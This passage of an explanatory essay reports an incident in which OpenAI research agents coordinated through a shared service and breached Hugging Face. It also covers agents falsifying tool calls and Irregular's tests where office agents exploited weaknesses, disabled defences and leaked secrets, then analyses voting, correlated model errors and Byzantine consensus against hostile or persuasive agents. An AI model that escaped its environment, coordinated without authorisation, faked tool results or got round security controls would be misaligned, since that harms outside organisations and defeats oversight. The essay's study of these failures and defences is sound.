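The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it. Blind spots shared by the model and the agents it investigates are another possible common cause of failure. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents under investigation had falsified, though the ones METR found were only small, obvious tests.

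The main events are well supported. Hugging Face had its own evidence, including more than 17,000 recorded events that it reconstructed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The counts of messages and agents are better supported than the claims about what the agents wanted.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package store from the research environment, and stopped all training and use of the research model. To address the weakness in the original boundary, it now requires high-risk work to run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network isolation. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share.

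Other changes address the slow response. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and evaluation, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's planned escalation rules now cover unauthorised coordination between agents, among other signals.

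OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its detection, so this doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect a different incident. Financiarul reports that even after the August measures, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, citing security problems, and suspended training of its most advanced systems.

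### Routine work in a simulated company

The task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so it is perhaps unsurprising that agents broke into other software too. Some months earlier, the security laboratory Irregular had tested agents on office work in a simulated corporate network. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes how agents built on publicly available models researched documents, helped with writing and maintained backups. The agents also looked for and exploited weaknesses, disabled security defences and got secrets past controls meant to prevent leaks.

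No one had told the agents to attack anything. In one scenario, an agent was denied access to a document, and the lead agent told it to get around the restriction instead of reporting it. However, the instructions did encourage persistence. According to the press report *'Exploit every vulnerability'*, Irregular told a senior agent to be a strong manager and to have its two sub-agents creatively work around any obstacles. A company might well write such a prompt, but it makes the agents' behavior less surprising.

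TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'* reports that the behaviour appeared "during several runs", which doesn't give a failure rate. Irregular was also looking for conditions that produce the behaviour, so its scenarios are not a random sample of office work. But they show that the behaviour can occur without a hacking test or an unreleased model.

Simulated companies also depend on isolation. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) describes a separate Irregular test in which a model reached a real company's live database in a handful of runs, after a mistake in naming the target sent it outside the simulation.

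### What this means for ordinary deployments

The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can form a large group through a service that nobody intended as a communication channel, and can seriously harm outsiders, but it doesn't show how often this happens. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the board. That is at most 6% if there were at least 20,000 agents, but METR's report doesn't give the exact number. Financiarul, again relaying Fortune, counts the incident among more than 100 in which agents from major laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. Calculating a rate from that count would also require the number of runs in which nothing happened.

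The setting was also unusual, because few companies run thousands of copies of a persistent research model for days, with the usual safeguards off, on tasks that may be impossible. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and even a low rate of compromise can still matter across millions of tasks. Irregular's tests are closer to ordinary work, but Irregular chose both the network and the prompts.

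A company whose agents process invoices can still look for the same conditions in its own system. An invoice with no purchase order is an impossible task if the orchestrator's instructions require every invoice to be paid by Friday. The pressure is greater if the agents can retry all night and can access passwords. The company could give the records agent a legitimate way to finish by letting it return an unmatched invoice to a clerk and counting that as a correct result.

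## Does adding redundant agents make the system more reliable?

How much redundant agents improve reliability depends on how often they fail together. If three intake agents read every invoice and the group takes the majority answer, the group can correct an error that one agent makes alone, but not one that two or three of them share. Agents that run on the same model may share errors, and nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model.

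### The arithmetic of three agents

Three intake agents with a majority vote are a case of triple modular redundancy (TMR). Let p be the probability that an intake agent reads an invoice correctly, and assume that the three agents err independently. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three could be the one that errs. The majority is right in both cases, so the group's reliability is

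p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three agents make independent errors and each is right 90% of the time, a majority vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting helps only if the agents are right more than half the time. At 50% accuracy it changes nothing, and at 40% the group is right only 35% of the time.

Now let half of each agent's 10% error come from a cause common to all three, such as an unfamiliar number format. On 5% of invoices, all three agents fail together. On the other 95%, each agent has a remaining error rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and the chance that at least two of them err is about 0.8%. The group's total error rate is

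0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%, about twice the figure for independent agents. Two more agents would barely reduce it.

| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Half of each agent's errors shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% |

However many agents the company adds, the second row cannot fall below 5%.

The voter can also fail. If it is right 98% of the time, three independent agents deliver the right answer only 95.3% of the time (0.972 × 0.98). Shared errors lower that to 92.4%, not much better than the 90% that one agent achieves without a voter. A short program that compares three amounts should do far better than 98%, but an agent that reads three written reports and decides which two agree may not.

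### N-version programming

Voting suits hardware because physical parts tend to wear out at different times, whereas three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a NASA-led experiment, points out that software doesn't automatically get the same benefit, because its faults come from its design.

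In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and a voter compares their outputs. Avizienis conjectured that separate teams would seldom make errors that coincide. He also suggested that the method might save money, because a vote among lightly tested versions could be more reliable than one carefully tested program.

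Engineers soon used a simpler form of the idea in working systems. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed. Neither system had to identify which program was right, because each could stop safely.

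In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the conjecture statistically. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

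Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Chance could not plausibly explain so many shared failures, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

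Students thousands of miles apart had made the same mistakes. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student checked for only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

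### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the mathematics of this idea in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. One version fails with probability E[θ], the average over all inputs, and two versions both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs can therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their authors never communicate and no program influences another.

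For example, suppose one invoice in five is scanned so badly that every intake agent has a 50% chance of misreading it, and the agents read all the others perfectly. Each agent is still wrong on 10% of invoices. Two agents are both wrong on 5% of them, five times the 1% that independence predicts. With three agents, the majority is wrong on half of the bad scans, so the group's error rate is also 10%. The company has paid for two more agents without reducing errors, even though the agents err independently on any given invoice.

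### In defence of diversity

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casually written classroom programs. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions in six languages, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the six-language study had never tested independence, because it counted identical faults, and two different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Eckhardt's team at NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, later analysed 20 versions written by a process close to the one the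 critics favoured. The team also rejected independence.

Another of the critics, Mark Joseph, pointed out that a group gives a wrong answer only when its members make similar errors at the same time. If most of them fail in different ways, no answer gets a majority, so the system accepts none. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output has also failed. That is a good reply for an interceptor, which must act immediately, but an invoice can wait for a person to check it. If two independent agents are each right 90% of the time and a clerk handles every disagreement, at most 1% of invoices go through with a wrong amount, compared with 2.8% for three such agents and a majority vote. The clerk would have to check about 18% of all invoices.

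Knight and Leveson's data also show that diversity helps. An average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while an average group of three, deciding by vote, failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.0001%. Voting cut the failure rate of NASA's versions from 0.6% to 0.02%. In either case, it would still have been a mistake to promise customers the reliability that the independence formula predicts.

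That promise matters most where failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. In commercial aviation, the target for critical systems is in practice no more than one failure in a billion hours. A group of agents handling invoices can tolerate far more frequent failures, so its owner can at least measure how much voting helps.

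### Do language models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% that random choice would give. On a second leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

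Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answers more often. But using models from different companies did not guarantee that their errors were independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

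The same problem affects reviewers. When Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the less accurate models scored too high, particularly those from the same company as the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. A reviewer in the invoice group may likewise accept the intake agent's mistakes if their models are closely related.

Some questions seem to be hard for every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Some of those questions may only look hard because the answer key is wrong.

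These agreement rates alone do not show how much a vote would help, because they don't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting directly. When several models missed a question, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

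### Knight and Leveson again, with generated code

Language models make N-version programming much less work, since a model can write another version in minutes. The 2026 DSN programme includes a poster on whether Knight and Leveson's finding holds for model-written code, and the same researchers gave a full answer a few weeks later.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a group of three 90%, and a group of five 91%.

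The study divided the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have allowed, to separate the effect of shared failures from the quality of the programs. In the invoice example with half the errors shared, voting adds 4.2 points of a possible 7.2, which is 59%. For generated code, groups of three achieved 43% of the possible gain and groups of five achieved 44%.

The programs were even more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on the overall dimensions of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged.

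In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

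Ron and colleagues nonetheless call N-version programming with agents a useful strategy. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, with no group failing more than 419 times. One program failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program average, so a large part of the benefit was protection against choosing that program. That protection is still valuable because the program had passed the same entry tests as the others.

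It is unclear whether better models will make voting more or less useful. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found, in a study of coding, that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two teams measured different things, and a strong model may avoid the simple coding errors that weaker models share but still choose the same tempting wrong option as other models on a difficult question. The coding study also left out the largest models available at the time.

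### A redundant agent for chemical hazards

Most of these studies apply voting to test questions or finished programs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds redundancy to one agent in a working pipeline that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, such as a warning that it is flammable. One agent finds the chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the statements. Tunctürk and colleagues replaced the third agent with three that ran on different models, and a voter kept each statement that at least two of them reported.

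Their method estimates a system's reliability from tests of its parts. They divide the inputs into classes by difficulty, here chemicals with one hazard statement and chemicals with several. For each agent and class, they estimate a range of failure rates instead of a single figure, because the estimate depends partly on their assumptions before testing. They then combine the ranges using a diagram that shows which failures cause others, including failures of the voter. They weight the classes by how often they expect each in use, and here they assumed that 80% of requests would involve chemicals with several statements.

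They submitted nine chemicals ten times to each model. No model failed on the chemicals with one statement.

| Configuration | Failures on chemicals with several statements | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
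| Majority vote, as observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote was much more reliable than the two weaker models but not clearly better than the best one, GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5-mini never fails, the vote is wrong only when the other two fail together and outvote it. If failures were independent, that would happen on about 4% of the harder chemicals (0.10 × 0.43). None of the 70 runs had such a double failure, so the observed range is lower than the calculated one.

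The vote failed once, when a server error lost a call to Gemini. The voter then required the two remaining models to agree, a rule that the diagram left out. One of them omitted a statement, so the voter dropped that statement. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that developers should test the voter like any other component, including what it does when an agent is missing. A voter that failed 5% of the time would raise the calculated range to 8.3–10.8%, about the same as using Gemini alone.

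Nine chemicals are too few to settle the comparison between the vote and GPT-5-mini. Their ranges overlapped when Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs. The models may also have reproduced some of the hazard statements from their training data. The study is more useful as an example of the method, which a company could apply to its own agents with a test set and the invoices it receives.

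### What should differ between the agents?

Nogueira and colleagues compared three ways of making a group of programs diverse. The table gives the share of the possible gain that groups of three achieved.

| What varied | Same for all three | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, but the gain depended on which models were paired. The best pair, an open OpenAI model and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59%, while some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing. No combination beat the best single model.

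Changing the prompt helped little, but the three prompts differed only in style: a direct request for the program, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. None gave the model new information. If a second intake agent's prompt explained German number formats, that agent probably would not repeat the €125,000 misreading. The company should then give every intake agent the same explanation, which removes the fault instead of relying on other agents to outvote it.

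Using different coding tools makes programs' failures modestly more diverse. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that both had failures. In 65% of the pairs written with the same tool, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of the pairs written with different tools.

Giving agents separate data could help more, but these experiments cannot show how much because every model worked from the same specification. The three hazard-reading agents also received the same page, so if the first agent had fetched the wrong page, all three would have read it accurately and agreed.

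A conventional program differs most from an agent because it doesn't interpret the page. Each program can do only a narrow job, so the company has to match it to a particular fault. The next table covers the misread amount and the fraudster's change of bank account, two faults from the invoice group.

| Second check | Catches the misread €125,000? | Catches the changed account? |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, run again | Unlikely | No |
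| A different model reading the same invoice | Perhaps | Unlikely, since the invoice itself is false |
| An agent that reads the purchase order | Only if the order gives an exact amount | Only if the order gives the account |
| A program that applies the number format of the supplier's country | Yes | No |
| A program that compares the account with the one on file | No | Yes, if the file is still correct |

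The two programs cost almost nothing to run, and either one could stop a payment without a vote. But they will also stop some genuine invoices, such as one from a supplier that really has changed banks.

### When a copy adds cost without protection

Running the same agent three times triples the cost of model calls. It protects against server outages and errors that vary between runs, but does little about mistakes the agent makes every time.

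In the hazard study, Qwen's 30 failures came from three chemicals, each of which it got wrong in all ten runs. A vote among three copies of Qwen would have failed on the same three chemicals. Gemini's seven failures all came from one chemical, and since it got that one wrong more often than right, a vote among copies would probably have been wrong slightly more often than a single copy. Both models ran at the setting that makes their output least random, so copies might differ more in other systems. A company can cheaply check whether its agent repeats its mistakes by rerunning it on invoices that it has already misread.

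Copies also don't protect against a fault that entered earlier in the chain, or against a hostile invoice, which will probably deceive every copy if it deceives one. Duplicating the agents that read and check is safer than duplicating the payments agent, because three agents with access to the bank might pay the same invoice three times.

Even a diverse group of agents may not be worth using if one agent is much better than the others. In both the hazard study and the legal benchmark, the best single agent did at least as well as the vote. The company should therefore run its own best agent on the same test invoices before adding two agents and a voter.

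## Can a group of agents decide correctly when some members are faulty or hostile?

A majority vote among three intake agents relies on each agent giving one answer and a trusted program counting the answers. But a hostile agent may give different answers to different agents, and there may be no trusted program. Researchers in distributed computing have studied this harder problem since about 1980, and they know exactly how many faulty members a group can tolerate. Several teams have tried to apply this work to language-model agents, and one claims its system tolerates far more faults than the theory allows.

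### The Byzantine generals problem

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described a group of generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. They must all attack or all retreat, but some are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. A solution must satisfy *agreement*, which means that all the loyal generals follow the same plan, and *validity*, which means that if the general giving the order is loyal, the other loyal generals carry it out.

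Three members can't meet both conditions if one of them may be faulty. Suppose the intake agent reports an invoice's amount to the records agent and the reviewer, which then tell each other what they received. The records agent received €1,250, but the reviewer claims to have received €125,000. Either the reviewer is lying or the intake agent sent two different amounts. If the reviewer is lying, validity requires the records agent to settle on €1,250. Because the records agent can't tell the two cases apart, it must also settle on €1,250 if the intake agent sent two amounts. But in that case the reviewer is sound and, by the same reasoning, must settle on €125,000, so the two sound agents disagree.

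Adding a fourth member solves the problem. Suppose the payments agent also receives the amount, and all three recipients tell one another what they received. If one recipient lies, each of the others still has two true reports and one false one. If the intake agent is the faulty member, all three recipients are sound, so they have the same three reports. They will then reach the same result if they apply the same rule, such as taking the majority and refusing to pay if there isn't one.

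A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. If 3f members were enough, three agents could each play the part of f members and so tolerate one faulty agent, which is impossible. Four members can tolerate one faulty member, and seven can tolerate two. If three of the seven are hostile, the group may still decide correctly most of the time, but every method it could use fails against some pattern of lies.

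This limit applies when agents can misreport what others told them. If every agent signs its reports with an unforgeable signature, the reviewer can't invent a report from the intake agent, and an intake agent that signs two different amounts can be caught when the others compare its reports. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that with such signatures, and messages that arrive on time, the honest agents can agree no matter how many others are faulty. But a signature proves only who sent a report, so an intake agent that a fraudster has deceived will still sign the wrong account number.

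### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Byzantine agreement keeps the sound members consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that their decision is correct. If seven reviewers read the same forged invoice and all approve it, they have reached agreement but will still pay a fraudster. The validity condition doesn't prevent this, because it only requires members to adopt what a sound source sent, and a sound source can be misinformed.

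A bank that keeps several copies of a ledger mainly needs such a method to make the copies agree, because conventional software works out the entries. The invoice group also has to judge whether an invoice is genuine, and no agreement protocol can do that.

### Assumptions that language models strain

Conventional systems assume that correct copies of a program produce the same output from the same input, so a copy that differs must be faulty. But two sound reviewers might write "matches the order" and "fine, apart from the damaged boxes", and a voter would have to decide whether they agree. Fixed fields for the amount, the account and the decision would make the outputs easier to compare. Sound reviewers could still disagree about whether 39 boxes match an order for 40, so being in the minority would not show that a reviewer is faulty.

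The designer also has to assume a maximum number of faulty members in advance. That number is hard to justify when all seven reviewers may fail together because they rely on the same model or document.

The system must also control who can join the group. Suppose two of the seven reviewers are hostile, and the company starts letting suppliers' agents vote. A fraudster who adds one more agent brings the hostile total to three of eight, which is over the limit. Yang and colleagues point out that some systems also create new agents during a run, which can change both the total and the number of hostile members. A claim to tolerate a certain fraction of hostile agents is therefore incomplete without a rule for who counts as a member, and such a rule requires identity checks.

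The most serious difficulty is that faults can spread through messages. In the Byzantine generals problem, a traitor can mislead a loyal general about the order but can't turn him into another traitor. A hostile AI agent can come close to doing this by passing on an injected instruction or a persuasive argument. If one hostile reviewer among seven wins over two others, the group has three faulty members.

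### Can agents agree at all?

Whether agents can agree when they all cooperate is a more basic question than whether they can withstand hostile members. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested it with a simple game in *Can AI Agents Agree?*. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 but has no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, it proposes a number, gives a reason, reads the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if they all hold the same number and one of the honest agents started with it.

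Even without hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention hostile agents, but in 59.1% when it warned that they might be present. A company that tells its reviewers to be suspicious of one another may therefore find that more of their decisions stall.

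Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. These attackers were weaker than Lamport's traitors because they had to send the same message to everyone. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely stopped on an invalid result. In distributed computing terms, the attackers damaged *liveness*, the property that the group eventually decides. Attacks like these on the invoice group would delay payments more often than they would send money to strangers.

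A short program could solve the version without attackers in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The agents failed because they had to negotiate a rule as well as a number. This is a good reason to leave the agreement to conventional software and use language models only to produce the proposals. Both models in the study are small, and stronger ones may negotiate better, but a company would gain little by relying on them to agree when it can use a fixed rule.

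### Weighting votes by confidence

The best-known attempt to adapt Byzantine fault tolerance to language models is CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to measure confidence. The simpler way is to have each agent state a confidence score between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The other is to feed the model's internal activations as it answers into a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

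Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. Next, the method averages the confidence of the agents supporting each answer and picks the answer with the highest average, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

Suppose six reviewers think an invoice is for €125,000, each with confidence 0.6, and one thinks it is for €1,250 with confidence 0.9. A majority vote would choose €125,000, but CP-WBFT chooses €1,250. This lets one good agent outweigh six bad ones that are less confident, but it also lets a single hostile agent outweigh everyone else by claiming a confidence of 1.0.

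Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which they labelled six, or 85.7%, as Byzantine. When every agent could message every other and the method read internal activations, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14.3% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. When the method used stated confidence instead, accuracy in the same arrangement rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics but only from 25.7% to 30% on safety. When the agents formed a tree, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 20% to 8.6%.

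### Does it really work with 85.7% faulty agents?

The "Byzantine" agents in these tests were weaker models trying to answer correctly. When the method used stated confidence, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini and the six others on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These faults were mild, as the starting accuracy of 70% on mathematics shows. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least 65% of the time on average.

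The version that reads activations was tested against agents that got every question wrong but weren't trying to deceive it. It also needs access to the internals of every agent's model. A company has that access for open models it runs itself, but not for a supplier's agent or most commercial models.

Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models to get them wrong. Even if the questions had been a random sample, getting all ten right would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

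Testing on more questions would give a better estimate of average accuracy, but it wouldn't prove a worst-case guarantee, which must hold whatever the faulty members do. A single counterexample would disprove such a guarantee. High average accuracy isn't enough in practice, because a fraudster who learns which 1% of invoices defeat a method can send only those.

CP-WBFT's results don't contradict the one-third limit, because the two concern different problems. In the generals problem, a loyal general can't work out the right order alone and has to rely on what others report. In a mathematics test, every agent has the question, and an agent that can solve it needs no messages from the others. The group then only has to recognise the correct answer, which can be possible even when six of seven agents are wrong. The experiments are evidence that a group can benefit from its strongest member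 when the others are weak rather than hostile.

### What happens when an attacker lies about its confidence

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) retested the version of CP-WBFT that relies on stated confidence against an attacker that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which an agent ignores what others claim about themselves. The designer sets F, the largest number of faulty neighbours that any sound agent may have, and each agent then works as follows.

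1. It answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It works through the problem and scores every answer it receives.
4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers and their scores, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

In the experiments, the seven agents went through steps 2 to 5 six times. Each agent called its model once at the start and twice in every round, so the group made 91 calls per question.

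The table gives the accuracy of the strong agents before and after they exchanged messages in a fully connected group. Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker, but the last row had three attackers and no weak agents.

| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
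| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The strong agents lost much of their accuracy under CP-WBFT because they dropped correct answers for wrong ones given with more confidence. This happened even with capable models; GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. SAC did far better, but it improved the strong agents' accuracy in only one of the five tests. In the last test, the four honest agents had every answer right before they communicated. If a trusted program had counted the first answers, the honest agents would have outvoted the three attackers every time, so the six rounds of discussion made the result slightly worse.

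SAC also depends on how the agents are connected. Lee and colleagues require an *(F + 1)-robust* network, meaning that for any two separate subgroups of agents, at least one contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that subgroup. This prevents the group from splitting into two subgroups that each hear mostly from their own members. A fully connected network of seven agents meets the requirement for F = 3, and no network of seven can meet it for a larger F.

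With such a network, Lee and colleagues prove that discarding answers never cuts the group into isolated parts. They also prove that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gives to any reliable agent's answer. This guarantee covers only scores, so an agent may still keep a wrong answer if its model tends to give convincing wrong answers high scores. SAC can allow three faulty members among seven, more than the classical limit, because it doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree or be right.

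The attacker was fairly easy to detect because it sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question. Lee and colleagues tested only this attack, and their agents used no tools. A plausible solution with one subtle mistake would be a harder test. The researchers also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and so keep its own wrong answer.

### Separating the workers from the judges

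Another way to stop agents from vouching for themselves is to have other agents judge their answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a system that does this without a leader. In earlier designs, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A hostile leader can waste a round with a bad proposal, and several hostile leaders in a row can cause a long delay. The group may also accept a mediocre proposal because it never considers the alternatives.

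In DecentLLMs, the workers answer the question separately and send signed answers to a panel of evaluators. A conventional Byzantine broadcast protocol prevents a worker from giving different answers to different evaluators. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts and whether its logic is consistent. The evaluators then share their scores through the same kind of broadcast and combine them, and the answer with the highest combined score wins.

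DecentLLMs combines evaluators' scores in a way that limits the influence of extreme ones. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer total scores of 80, 85 and 90, and two hostile ones give it 0. The average is 51, but the median is 80. DecentLLMs uses the *geometric median*, which extends the median to several criteria at once by finding the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the evaluators' scores.

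On 100 questions from a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting schemes that use a leader. Jo didn't run those schemes in full, but assumed that the leader would propose a middling answer that could just win enough votes, which favours DecentLLMs. The evaluators were also much stronger models than most of the workers, and Jo didn't report how well an evaluator would have done by answering the questions directly. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus regardless of how many agents were hostile. The other two schemes took longer with each hostile leader, assuming the worst case, in which hostile leaders follow one another.

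Jo tested resistance to attack on one question by adding hostile evaluators to a panel of eight honest ones. One worker was also hostile and had inserted advertising and changed numbers in its answer. The hostile evaluators gave this worker full marks and everyone else zero. The panel chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators and the hostile worker's answer with seven. This fits Jo's formula, which sets the limit at six for a panel of 15, but the eight honest evaluators were still a majority when the hostile answer won. Colluding evaluators can all give identical scores, which increases their influence on the geometric median because honest evaluators' scores differ.

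The honest evaluators also made mistakes. In the same example, one honest worker's wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, close to the winner's 88.2, while a correct answer received only 55.6. The broadcast protocol and the geometric median can prevent a minority of evaluators from distorting the panel's scores, but they cannot make the honest evaluators' judgments more accurate. Lee and colleagues also object that every evaluator must be able to reach every worker, which adds messages as the group grows.

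### Talking a group into a wrong decision

The attackers in these experiments did little more than send bad answers, false confidence or unfair scores. In other studies, attackers use the discussion itself. Yang and colleagues describe research on persuasion in which one debater steers otherwise sound members towards a wrong conclusion. Berdoz and colleagues cite a study by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic in which a single deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of combining several models' answers.

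An attacker may be able to mislead a group without lying. In *Lying with Truths*, one of the studies that Yang and colleagues review, agents lead a group to a false belief using only true statements. For example, a hostile records agent could tell the reviewers that a supplier has sent forty genuine invoices, that the order number exists and that an e-mail last week announced a new bank account, but leave out that the e-mail came from an address nobody had seen before. A fact-checker would find no errors in these statements. A form that always includes the sender's address would be a better defence, because the records agent could not withhold it.

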